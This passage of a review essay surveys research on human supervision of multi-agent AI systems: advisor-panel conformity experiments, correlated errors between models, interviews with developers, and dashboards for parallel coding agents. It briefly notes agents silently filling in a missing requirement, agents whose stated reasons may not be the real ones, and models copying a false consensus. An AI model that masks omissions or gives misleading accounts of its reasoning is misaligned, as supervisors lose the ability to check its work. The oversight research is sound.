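Someone who always accepted the preferred plan would have been correct 62.5 percent of the time. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people accept more of an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. In this study, people became better at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. One likely reason is that participants had information the agent had failed to take into account, so they could spot the gap in its reasoning.

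But more detail does not always help. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues describes two experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that suggested route changes for a convoy. In the first, people followed bad suggestions less often when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The benefit disappeared when the agent also said how old the fog report was, perhaps because people found it hard to interpret. In the second, people had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons did not help overall. Bhaskara reviewed five transparency studies, including the one by Mercado and colleagues, and noted that none had directly tested whether transparency improved people's mental models.

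An agent that speaks for a fleet makes the fleet much easier to understand if that agent also makes the decisions, as the planning agent did in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues. A swarm has no such agent, and the planner in the password project did not choose the 24 hours.

With the spokesperson design, the supervisor also cannot see disagreement or lost information unless the agent reports them. Mercado and colleagues could not study this risk because, as Bhaskara notes, the information behind the agent's explanations was always accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong. Participants had to notice what the agent had failed to consider, but did not have to check whether its account of the fleet was misleading. Their success suggests a simple improvement for the password project. If the planner had shown the supervisor the brief before sending it, the supervisor could have compared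 it with the original request and might have noticed that the hour was missing.

Fleets can also have more than one such agent. *Human-Agent Teaming For Effective Multirobot Management*, which describes research at the US Army Research Laboratory, contrasts a design in which one agent manages all the vehicles with one that divides the work among specialised agents, including an asset manager and a planning manager. The second design is more like the planner, coder and reviewer, because mistakes can occur when one specialist hands work to another.

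### Simple robots and language-model agents

The drone experiment is good evidence that people can supervise agents that influence one another. Participants with the abstract display correctly answered 90 percent of questions about 800 interacting drones, including questions about what would happen next. But each drone was always in one of four states, and one committed drone was much like another, so operators could learn most of what mattered from the number of drones in each state. The planner, coder and reviewer have different roles and different information. A display showing that all three were satisfied with the work would have been accurate but would have given the supervisor no information about the missing hour.

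Swarm designers also know the rules the robots follow. They can run the swarm without an operator to see what a person adds, and they can calculate where the robots will be in 20 seconds. A company can run the password project many times to estimate how often the time limit disappears, but it can't use a few simple rules to calculate what the planner will write next. An agent's history also grows as it works, so the same message may have a different effect later in the job.

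Engineers can measure how often messages between robots are lost or late. Communication in the password project was perfect by those measures, because every message arrived promptly and intact. To detect the fault, someone would have to compare the meaning of the brief with that of the request.

Naiseh and colleagues surveyed only swarms, excluding systems whose robots have explicit goals and carry out both individual and group plans. Many groups of generative agents are closer to the excluded systems. The planner, coder and reviewer resemble a fleet because the planner assigns the work, and a swarm because the members change one another's behaviour. Neither the drone experiment nor the one by Mercado and colleagues tested people supervising a group with both features.

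## Experiments with panels of AI advisers and conversation partners

Experts who supervise robot swarms want to know how many of the robots agree. People who ask several AI systems the same question can see this directly, because the answers appear side by side. A few recent experiments vary how many AIs a person hears from and whether those AIs agree.

Social psychologists had already studied the same situation with human groups. In experiments from the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to do an easy visual task after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. They repeated that answer in 37 percent of these trials. People may conform because they treat the group's view as evidence of what is true (informational conformity) or because they want to fit in (normative conformity). Informational conformity makes sense when the group's agreement really is evidence, but the wish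 to fit in is just as strong when the group is wrong.

### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 crowd workers advice from panels of AIs. Each participant did one of three tasks: predicting whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again. For each of 50 cases, participants read a profile, made a first prediction, saw each adviser's prediction and explanation in turn, and then made a final prediction.

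The advisers were decision trees, small programs that reach a prediction through a series of questions about the profile. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70 percent. The language model GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction based on the three features that had influenced it most. The advisers had no access to one another's answers.

Participants' first predictions were right about 64 percent of the time. On the income task, final accuracy averaged 70.6 percent with one adviser and 73.7 percent with three. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from about 64 to 68 percent. Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. There was no sign that a bigger panel keeps helping, but with about 30 people in each group, the results don't prove that five advisers are worse than three.

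### Measuring reliance on a panel

Weight of advice doesn't suit Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks, which had yes-or-no answers and up to five advisers. They treated the majority's answer as the advice and looked at cases where it differed from the participant's first prediction. With only two possible answers, exactly one side is right in each of these cases. That gives two measures of appropriate reliance:

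- Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's answer when the AI was right and they were wrong.
- Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which people kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

Someone who always follows the AI scores 100 percent on the first and 0 percent on the second, while someone who relies on it perfectly appropriately scores 100 percent on both. Neither score changed significantly with the number of advisers, but both depended on whether the advisers agreed. The table gives the results for panels of three.

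| Task | Panel | Switched to the panel's answer | Corrected a wrong answer (RAIR) | Kept a right answer (RSR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 84% | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Split | 44% | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 56% | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | Split | 28% | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 63% | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | Split | 35% | 37% | 65% |

When the panel was unanimous, people corrected more of their own mistakes but also gave up more of their correct answers. On the income task, they abandoned a correct answer about four times in five. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Where people and panel had first disagreed about income, the final answer was right 57 percent of the time with a unanimous panel and 51 percent with a split one. The difference was not significant on the other two tasks. Explanations from a single AI had a similar effect in experiments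 by Bansal and colleagues, where people accepted more advice, both correct and incorrect.

In panels of five, a single dissenter made people significantly less likely to switch answers on the reoffending and dating tasks, but not on the income task. Unanimous panels made people more confident in their answers, while three-to-two splits tended to make them less confident.

### When agreement is evidence

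Whether people were wrong to follow a unanimous panel depends on how the advisers' errors overlap. Suppose that each adviser is right 70 percent of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority of three is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4 percent

The same calculation for five advisers gives 83.7 percent. Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if voters are independent and each is right more often than not. But if the advisers all make the same errors, the majority is right 70 percent of the time, however many advisers there are.

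The theorem concerns the majority's overall record, whereas a person sees one particular vote. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out what that vote should tell them. If K independent advisers are each right with probability p, a unanimous panel is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K)

When three advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time all agree, they are right 92.7 percent of the time. For a split vote, the exponent is the margin between the two sides instead of K. A two-to-one or three-to-two majority has a margin of one, so it is right 70 percent of the time, the same as a single adviser. A four-to-one majority has a margin of three, so it is as reliable as three advisers who all agree.

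This helps explain why five advisers can help less than expected. If five advisers are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, they split three to two in 44 percent of cases and all agree in only 17 percent. Tsuchiya and Baba found that advice did not significantly improve accuracy when the panel split three to two, and they think the near-even vote confused people. The arithmetic suggests that such a vote also contains little information. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a two-to-one vote should contain just as little, and people did improve after seeing those.

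Sasahara and colleagues show that as a panel grows, its majority becomes more reliable but visible disagreement becomes more common. With 20 independent advisers, each 90 percent accurate, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61 percent of cases. A user who reads every split as a warning will distrust many correct answers.

Someone who has already formed an opinion must also weigh it against the advice. Suppose a person who is right 64 percent of the time disagrees with one adviser who is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The adviser is right and the person wrong with probability 0.70 × 0.36 = 0.252, and the reverse has probability 0.30 × 0.64 = 0.192, so the adviser is right in 57 percent of disagreements. If three such advisers with independent errors all disagree with the person, they are right 88 percent of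 the time. If the three always make the same errors, they are right only 57 percent of the time, the same as a single adviser.

On Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, unanimous panels seem to have been right even less often when they disagreed with participants. I estimate from the reported averages that they were right in only about half of those disagreements. Unanimous panels were very accurate overall, but many of those cases were probably easy ones that participants had also got right. The panels' decision trees were all trained on the same 500 cases, which may be why they were so often wrong together on the harder ones.

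### Agreement between two calls to one model

In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, unanimous and split panels advised on different cases, and the unanimous panels were more accurate. People may therefore have followed unanimous panels partly because those cases were easier. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference in accuracy. Its 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers called the model three times for each car, once with photographs, once with specifications, and once with both to produce the overall advice. They chose the cars so that this advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the first two calls agreed, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was right.

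Half of the participants saw only the overall advice, and the other half also saw the two separate assessments. When the assessments agreed, seeing them made people follow correct advice more often (80.0 versus 70.8 percent) but reject wrong advice less often (25.0 versus 37.5 percent). When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference.

The figures for wrong advice come from only eight cars on which the assessments agreed, so their exact size is uncertain. Nobody told participants that agreement was uninformative, and they received no feedback from which they could have learned it, so it would be unfair to call them irrational. A supervisor of generative agents is often in the same position, seeing two approvals without knowing whether the second adds any information to the first.

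### Conversations about opinions

Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, studied questions of opinion rather than predictions with right answers, such as those about income. Their 94 participants discussed whether self-driving cars should be allowed on roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. Each participant talked with one, three or five agents, which took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. The arguments were scripted and were the same in every condition. Three agents took turns making the points that a single agent made alone, so any effect of the number of agents could not come from better or more arguments.

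Participants rated their opinions on a six-point scale before and after talking with the agents. When the agents opposed them, people who talked with three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view, while those who talked with one moved 0.16 points away from it. The five-agent group did not differ significantly from the one-agent group. When the agents agreed with them, people who talked with five agents became 0.58 points more extreme, compared with 0.13 points for those who talked with three. In separate analyses by topic, the shift towards the agents' view was significant for video games but not for self-driving cars.

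Song and colleagues suggest that five opponents felt so overbearing that people resisted them. Psychologists call this reactance: people push back when they feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but it fits the questionnaires, in which the five-agent group reported more pressure to agree than the one-agent group on both topics. In written answers, one person in the one-agent group mentioned pressure, compared with four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group.

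Two features of the study make it harder to attribute the pressure to the number of agents alone. A host agent ran each conversation, and some participants said it pointed out that the other agents all agreed. One participant said this "made me feel like an outsider". The host could not make that comment when there was only one agent. The five-agent group was also nearly seven years younger on average than the others, and younger people in that group tended to report more pressure.

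### Watching one AI persuade another

In an experiment reported in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 participants chatted with an agent that encouraged them to eat more healthily. In three of the four groups, the agent also tried to persuade a second agent, called Yuu, which began by raising doubts. Yuu accepted the argument on the third of five turns in two of these groups and never accepted it in the other. Participants in that last group and in one of the two groups where Yuu was persuaded had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

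People's willingness to eat better increased more when Yuu was persuaded than when it wasn't. Among people who had chatted with Yuu beforehand, the difference was 0.63 points on a five-point scale. Compared with people who talked to the persuader alone, the group with the unpersuaded Yuu had a significantly smaller increase, by 0.36 points, but neither group with a persuaded Yuu differed significantly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a sceptical AI can weaken persuasion than that a persuaded one can strengthen it.

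After the conversation, participants also rated how far they had accepted the argument at each turn. In both groups with a persuaded Yuu, these ratings rose sharply at the turn when Yuu gave in. Yuu's change of mind was not evidence of the argument's quality, because the researchers had programmed it to switch to new instructions at that point whatever the persuader had said. Someone who watches a coder convince a reviewer may likewise take the reviewer's change of mind as a sign that the coder was right, which it can be only if the reviewer would have rejected a bad argument.

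### Evidence or pressure

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that the conformity their panels produced was at least partly informational. But Song and colleagues conclude that the conformity in their study was only normative, because people reported more pressure with more agents but no more informational influence. Song and colleagues suggest that people see several agents as one system repeating itself.

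Differences between the tasks may explain much of this disagreement. When a question has a right answer, another adviser's vote can be evidence about that answer. In a debate on violent video games, a fifth agent that presents part of the same script adds little that a participant could treat as evidence. Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment also saw the advisers disagree on some cases, which gave them reason to treat the advisers as separate sources, while Song and colleagues' agents never disagreed.

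Both conclusions also rest on imperfect measures. Song and colleagues measured informational influence partly by asking participants whether the agents' opinion had influenced their decision, but someone who gave in to pressure could also answer yes. Tsuchiya and Baba tested 18 correlations between how often people switched and either how much pressure they felt or how intelligent they thought the AI was. Three were significant, when chance alone would produce about one.

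A further test casts some doubt on whether normative pressure explains why people follow AI panels in prediction tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba gave 88 of their participants three advisers with faces, names and a conversational tone. If people had been following the panel mainly to fit in, more human-like advisers should have had a stronger effect. Neither accuracy nor reliance changed significantly, although on the income task people who felt more pressure from these advisers also switched answers more often.

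Three advisers did better than five in two experiments, but the experiments probably don't replicate each other, because the explanations differ. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the result to panels of five that were nearly evenly split, while Song and colleagues attribute it to groups of five that were unanimous. Neither supports a general rule that three is the right number of agents.

### Agents that share a model

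Decision trees are a poor substitute for language models in one important respect. Their errors overlap because they learned from the same small set of cases, whereas language models share much larger influences, such as similar training text and often the same developer. Researchers have measured how much their errors overlap by calculating how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

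Here k is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their errors. The panel is worth k independent votes if r is 0 and one vote if r is 1.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected if their errors had been independent. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

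A similar pattern appears on questions with firmer answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common, as did models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

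Agents in a group often run on the same model, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from the same model. By the formula, five such answers are worth between 1.0 and 1.6 independent votes. If the supervisor of the password project gave the request to five coders running on one model, five matching programs might be little better evidence than one.

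### Agents that read one another's drafts

Correlation can also come from the agents' messages. Suppose that one of three advisers answers first, and the other two each copy that answer half the time and otherwise answer independently. Each adviser is still right 70 percent of the time, so nobody could detect the copying from their individual records. But the votes now mean something different:

| | Independent | Copy half the time | Always copy |
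|---|---|---|---|
| Panel is unanimous | 37% | 63% | 100% |
| Unanimous panel is right | 93% | 80% | 70% |
| Majority is right | 78% | 72% | 70% |

When AI advisers copy one another, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If people respond to unanimity as they did in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, they will defer to these panels more often despite having less reason to.

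Language models do copy others' answers to some extent. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested six leading models on choices between words, and all six shifted towards an answer presented as the consensus. They shifted considerably when the consensus word was close in meaning to the one they preferred, and almost never when it was far from it. If the same holds for longer work, a plausible mistake, such as a 24-hour limit, will spread more easily than an absurd one.

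Reading another agent's draft can also improve an answer. The table leaves this out because it is based on the assumption that agents copy right and wrong answers equally often. Sasahara and colleagues cite an experiment in which a false consensus led models to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly alone, but a single peer arguing for the right answer reduced these errors. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem also caught one another's mistakes. Discussion may therefore improve a group's answer but make it harder for a person to interpret the agents' agreement.

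Tsuchiya and Baba propose that AIs could debate before giving advice, so that users see a consensus or a summary of the arguments instead of a confusing split. They acknowledge that this could hide useful disagreement. Sasahara and colleagues recommend recording the votes before combining them. The equivalent for agents that debate would be to save each agent's answer before it reads the others' answers, so that the supervisor can see whether three agents reached the same conclusion separately or two of them adopted it from the third.

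Even if the answers had been saved, they would not have revealed the missing hour in the password project, because the coder and the reviewer worked from the same brief.

None of the experiments with people tested this kind of interaction. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers exchanged no messages, and neither did the separate calls in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues. Song and colleagues' agents followed a script. Yuu responded to another agent, but the researchers had decided the outcome in advance. The experiments show how people respond when AIs appear to agree, but not whether people can tell if the agents agree because they checked one another or because they copied one another.

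### An explanation from every member

Showing each agent's reasons could help a person check whether the agents had different grounds for agreeing. If one adviser mentions someone's education and another mentions their working hours, the second explanation adds information. But each explanation supports its own agent's answer, so a person who disagrees with a unanimous panel of three reads three arguments against their view and none for it, even if the three arguments are the same.

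In Song and colleagues' experiment, people felt more pressure to agree when more speakers presented the same arguments, which shows that the pressure can grow without any new information. Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment also couldn't skip the repetition, because they had to identify the features each adviser had emphasised before continuing. One wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring", and another reported that the majority seemed more correct when AIs kept presenting a different view.

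Mishra and colleagues tested explanations directly by showing some participants only the overall advice and others the overall advice plus both separate assessments, each with its own explanation. The fuller display raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 67.8 to 77.4 percent, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 43.8 to 35.4 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent because the advice was usually right. Following it every time would have given 75 percent accuracy. If the AI had been less accurate than its users, the same display could have lowered their accuracy.

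Showing people an argument for the opposite answer may help more. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), people tried to spot fake reviews with advice from a model, and they overrelied on it less often when they also saw an argument against its prediction. The study tested only one task, using reviews selected to be difficult for the model. A company could try the same approach by asking one agent to make the best case for rejecting the code. That agent would need to see the supervisor's original request as well as the brief.

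## Interviews with people who build and use multi-agent generative systems

Naik and colleagues asked whether findings about single agents carry over to groups. They interviewed 13 people who build groups of agents for their own work about how they picture the groups and what they need from them. These people see real exchanges between agents, including ones that go wrong, whereas the agents in the experiments with AI advisers and conversation partners either exchanged no messages or followed a plan the researchers had set.

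### Thirteen early adopters at Microsoft

The researchers first tried to recruit outside Microsoft by contacting 18 people from an earlier survey of online developer communities. They received one reply and excluded it, so all 13 participants worked at Microsoft. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer or data scientist, and five had non-technical ones, such as product manager or designer. They had all built multi-agent tools and used them at work, for tasks such as writing release notes and analysing suspicious emails.

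Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Participants described multi-agent AI in their own words, explained how they used a tool they had built, and discussed its limits and what transparency meant to them. The researchers turned each person's answers into a cognitive map, a diagram of the concepts someone uses and how they connect. They then used thematic analysis to group the 89 concepts in these maps into themes.

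Interviews like these show what people believe and say they need, and can uncover problems an experimenter would not have thought to test. They can't show whether meeting those needs would improve trust or results. Because all thirteen participants worked at one company and used prototypes and internal tools, the interviews also can't show how common a belief is elsewhere. Someone who describes agents as a team of experts may still predict correctly that the reviewer agent sees only the planner agent's brief.

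Three other papers appear to report on the same interviews. *Exploring Early Adopters' Use of AI Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Naik, Snellinger et al., 2025) and *Designing with Multi-Agent Generative AI* (Naik, Toombs et al., 2025) cover what the participants built and how they designed it. The tools supported teamwork, productivity, customer service, creative work and security. The participants' main design concerns were managing complexity, making the agents' work visible, and balancing the agents' autonomy with human oversight. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi et al., 2026) concentrates on transparency and has the same number of participants, the same split between technical and non-technical jobs, and the same 89 codes. The four papers agree, but they probably amount to one piece of evidence.

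### What each picture predicts

Naik and colleagues describe four metaphors for a group of agents: a team of experts, a front and back office, a construction site, and a personal shopper who visits specialist shops. They credit the last three to one participant, who had a non-technical job and less than a year's experience, so the list gives examples of how people picture these groups but doesn't show which pictures are common. Other participants compared agents to software components.

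The researchers did not test whether these pictures lead to correct predictions, but the missing hour in the password project could be used to test this.

| Picture | What it predicts correctly | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Team of experts | Members divide the work and can misunderstand one another | The reviewer would bring separate experience and question an odd choice |
| Front and back office | The supervisor sees only what the planner reports | The back office could look up the original order |
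| Construction site | A fault in early work affects whatever comes later | Everyone has the same approved drawings, and a fault belongs to the trade whose work contains it |
| Personal shopper | One agent represents the person and consults specialists | The specialists don't affect one another, and the person chooses among several options |
| Software components | An agent can use only what it receives | The same input always gives the same output |

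The most misleading way to picture the reviewer agent is as a member of a team of experts. The coder and reviewer agents may share one language model, and neither saw the customer's request. A human engineer and a human reviewer have usually had different training and made different mistakes, and both may have heard the request. A supervisor who imagines the agents as two experts will therefore overrate the reviewer's approval.

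A programmer who thinks of agents as components is more likely to find the missing hour, because programmers routinely check what a function receives. One participant compared agents to small functions with "a single input and a very predictable output". But an ordinary function that requires a time limit stops with an error if it doesn't get one, whereas the coder agent filled in a plausible number and continued.

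Several participants also described dividing and conquering. One said that a smaller task has a higher chance of completion, but dividing a job does not necessarily make the whole job more likely to succeed. Suppose three agents each complete one step of a job 95 percent of the time, and each of the two handoffs preserves everything the next agent needs 95 percent of the time. If the failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole job succeeds 0.95⁵ = 77 percent of the time. Dividing the work then helps only if a single agent would have succeeded less often than that.

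The participants themselves did not necessarily make the mistakes their metaphors suggest. They also described failures that these pictures leave out.

### Errors, loops and unpredictability

One participant had seen agents produce false information or lose track of the context, and the errors then grew as one agent's output became another's input. Naik and colleagues consider this especially serious when agents run with little human oversight.

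Two participants had seen agents get stuck in loops, repeating an exchange that added little or nothing. This can happen even if each agent's behaviour makes sense on its own. For example, a reviewer may reject code for being too long, then reject the shorter version for leaving out error messages. The coder puts the messages back, and the cycle starts again. A supervisor who sees only "review is under way" can't tell this apart from useful revision.

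Participants also found groups of agents unpredictable, and said that larger groups were much harder to manage. If any agent can pass a job to any other, a job passed five times from a given starting agent can take 2⁵ = 32 routes in a group of three and 9⁵ = 59,049 in a group of ten. A fixed order of work leaves only one route, though each agent's output can still vary.

Participants disagreed about how much unpredictability to accept. Two were willing to accept varied outputs, which Naik and colleagues associate with flexibility and creativity. Another preferred to have a person direct the agents, particularly where mistakes would have serious consequences. They may have disagreed partly because they had different work in mind, since an unexpected idea for a newsletter does less harm than an unexpected change to a login system.

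### Traces, visible exchanges and checkpoints

Naik and colleagues conclude that people need inter-agent traceability and "collective reasoning visibility", meaning a view of how the group reached its result. These are the researchers' terms. The participants asked for more concrete things, which *So There's a Catch-22 Here* describes in more detail:

- a log of what information the agents fetched, which tools they chose and how they interacted
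- a group chat that the user can scroll through, if the agents work by conversation
- a diagram of who passes work to whom, if they follow a set process
- a view of what each agent knows when it makes a decision
- a clear statement of what the system can't do

Some of these would be more useful than others in the password project. A diagram would show work passing from the planner to the coder to the reviewer, as the supervisor expected. The group chat would include the brief, so a careful reader could compare it with the original request. The most promising is the view of what each agent knows. The participant who suggested it said that an agent's context is "where some corruption could happen". A display that listed each of the supervisor's requirements and marked which agents had received it would show the missing hour without anyone having to read the whole conversation.

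Naik and colleagues also see a need for people to intervene at critical points, through checkpoints that users define. A checkpoint between planning and coding would let the supervisor see the brief before the mistake spread, whereas one at the end would show only the planner's misleading summary. Even a well-placed checkpoint may fail, since most people in the experiment by He and colleagues could not fix the flawed currency plan, although they could edit it.

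The "catch-22" in the 2026 paper's title comes from a participant who thought transparency was essential for long-term trust but that new customers would first want proof the system worked. Another said developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. If so, companies may not build good logs until after the first failure they need to investigate. In the password project, they might not investigate at all, because few customers would complain that a link lasted too long.

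### Technical and non-technical users

According to Naik and colleagues, technical users wanted detailed control and the ability to follow exchanges between agents, while non-technical users preferred guided workflows, simpler oversight and predictable outcomes. The evidence for this division is weak. Two of the participants they cite as examples of technical users' views have non-technical jobs in the paper's participant list. The participant who wanted to know what each agent knew at every moment also had a non-technical job. They also attribute the wish for predictable results to both groups.

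The information a person needs may depend more on their goal than on their job. One participant said developers need enough detail to isolate a bug, whereas users need a clear account of how the system works and what its pros and cons are. The supervisor of the password project needs both at different times. A short summary is enough on most days, but a supervisor who suspects a mistake needs to see the messages.

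### People who did not build the agents

Rapp, Feick and colleagues (2026), in *Who Did What?*, studied people who had no part in building the system they used. Their participants were crowd workers in the European Union, who completed four office-style tasks by chatting with a group of agents. An orchestrator could call on specialists in generating ideas, finding facts, teaching a topic and analysing data. There were four ways of showing which agents had contributed:

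- a short text that named the agents
- a longer text that also gave each agent's purpose
- one picture, or avatar, that combined the symbols of the agents involved
- separate answers, each beside its own agent's avatar

The researchers analysed questionnaires from 121 people and interviewed 20, five per version. In the interviews, people who had seen separate avatars distinguished the agents most clearly. Many of the others thought there was only one agent. One who had seen the short text said, "I felt like I was talking to the same person." Some people ignored the longer text, and one wasn't sure whether it was part of the answer.

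Rapp and colleagues suggest that separate avatars can support clearer mental models, but the questionnaires showed no significant differences in trust, mental workload or satisfaction with the explanations. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the study could have missed small effects. It also didn't test whether people could predict what the agents would do, so it could have missed an improvement in their mental models. Still, the interview results were more favorable to the avatars than the questionnaire results were.

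Some comments suggest that showing the agents separately could also mislead people. One participant reasoned that an answer was probably true if "all the angles check out". All the agents ran on the same small language model, so their agreement may have been weak evidence. Another participant trusted answers more when the text credited an agent that specialised in facts. This looks like component-specific trust, but the participant based it on the agent's stated role, not its record.

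In *One Body, Many Minds*, Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven experts in human-computer interaction to watch a robot that spoke for several agents. The robot's main agent consulted the others out of sight in one version, handed the conversation to a specialist in another, and consulted each specialist in front of the user in the third. The experts thought hidden consultation suited everyday requests, such as planning a birthday party, while visible specialists suited more complex work, such as organising an office event. They considered open consultation necessary when a user asked for an explanation.

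These experts also offered new metaphors for agents that create other agents, including a family tree and an organisation chart. A family tree shows where an agent came from, but not which other agents' work it has read. The experts also wanted to know which agent was handing work to which, and one suggested that the recipient confirm receipt. In the password project, the coder could truthfully confirm that the brief had arrived, but the confirmation would help only if it repeated the brief to the supervisor.

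Other users may want agents to disagree with them. In *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?*, Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) discuss a multi-agent tool for seeking different perspectives. They see using such agents as preparation for talking to colleagues, and consider how designers could make the agents challenge users more.

### Guidelines from researchers

Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, derived 24 guidelines from expert opinion and earlier studies. They began with a workshop for 15 experts, then extracted 481 recommendations from 93 papers on how people work with language models. They wrote 27 guidelines from these, which they revised and merged after consulting ten more experts. The guidelines cover a team's work from setting it up to recording what it learned. Some apply to the agents, and others to the people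 who work with them, the team's designers or the organisation.

Several of the 24 headings would be useful to the supervisor of the password project. One calls for people and agents to break down the task together, which would give the supervisor a chance to see the brief. Others call for execution that everyone can follow, information for checking results, and regular audits. But none of the 24 mentions messages between agents, and a company could show the supervisor its planner's work without showing what the reviewer had received.

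The ten experts judged the guidelines against short stories in which a person and an agent had problems. They found the guidelines relevant to coding and legal work, but less relevant to booking travel or looking after one's health. One expert asked about the travel example, "Who is the team here?" Experts also worried that step-by-step explanations could make people rely on agents too much, so Yurrita and colleagues changed "explanations" to "information" in a guideline about what to provide. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues support that worry, but the new wording doesn't remove the risk, because people can also rely too much on a list of sources.

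All 25 experts worked at academic institutions. Nobody has yet tested whether teams that follow the guidelines do better, and Yurrita and colleagues call the guidelines a starting point for organisations to adapt.

### Would one long-running agent cause the same problems?

None of these studies compared a group of agents with a single agent doing the same work, so the interviews can't show which complaints are specific to groups. The workshop held by Yurrita and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. Its example was OpenAI's Operator, a single agent that carries out tasks on websites. Even with one agent, the experts asked for step-by-step transparency, requests for consent, limits on what the agent could access, and clear moments for handing control between person and agent. People who ask for these things when they use a group may be reacting to the agents' autonomy rather than their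 number.

Most of the failures that Naik and colleagues report could also happen with one agent that works for a long time:

| Complaint | How one agent could cause it | What a group adds |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that spread | It builds on its own earlier mistake | The next agent may never see where the mistake began |
| Lost context | Its software shortens a long history | Every handoff can leave something out |
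| Loops | It keeps retrying a method that fails | Two agents can keep undoing each other's changes |
| Unpredictability | The same request produces different results | The order of work and the agents involved can also vary |
| Hidden reasoning | Its stated reasons may not be the real ones | No agent's reasons need cover the whole result |
| Leaks of confidential material | It includes a secret in its answer | A secret can reach an agent that was never meant to have it |

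The missed currency exchange in the experiment by He and colleagues is an example of lost context with a single agent. A single log would contain the request, the plan and the action. In the password project, the coder's and reviewer's logs could both be complete and still not mention the one-hour limit. Someone investigating the failure would also have to find the planner's log and match its messages to those in the other two logs.

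## Trials of tools for supervising several generative agents

The early adopters at Microsoft wanted to see what their agents sent each other, but interviews can't show whether this would help. A few research teams have built tools that make agents' work more visible and tested them with developers. Some measured how much work the developers got done, and others measured how well they could explain or repair a failure.

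### Keeping several coding agents busy

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied developers who run several AI coding sessions at once. They first interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation, half of them PhD interns. These developers did about 45 percent of their coding with several sessions running, most often three. They usually opened another session to avoid waiting for the first, then found it tiring to keep track of them all. One developer could not remember what they had told the agent in the first window by the time they returned to it.

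The researchers sorted the developers' habits into five practices, whose initials spell PILOT:

- Planning: choosing tasks of a manageable size and preparing what each agent needs to know
- Isolating: dividing the work so that agents don't interfere with one another's files
- Logging: keeping notes of instructions, decisions and results
- Observing: arranging the screen so that every session is easy to check
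- Triaging: working out which session needs attention first

Developers were most likely to miss sessions where an agent had hit an error or was waiting for an answer.

The tool, also called ParallelPilot, runs beside a developer's usual coding software. Before work starts, it shows which tasks would change the same file or need another task's result, and proposes an order. A dashboard then sorts the tasks into columns for done, running and next. Each running task has a card that lists the files the agent has touched and summarises its activity in one line. If the agent has a question, the card turns yellow, blinks and displays the question. The card is green when the agent reports that it has finished. The developer can click through to the agent's window to reply or inspect the work.

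In the trial, 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, each worked on two small apps. They used ParallelPilot for one app and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot alone for the other. They had 20 minutes per app to complete six tickets, each a short description of a change to make.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
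| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
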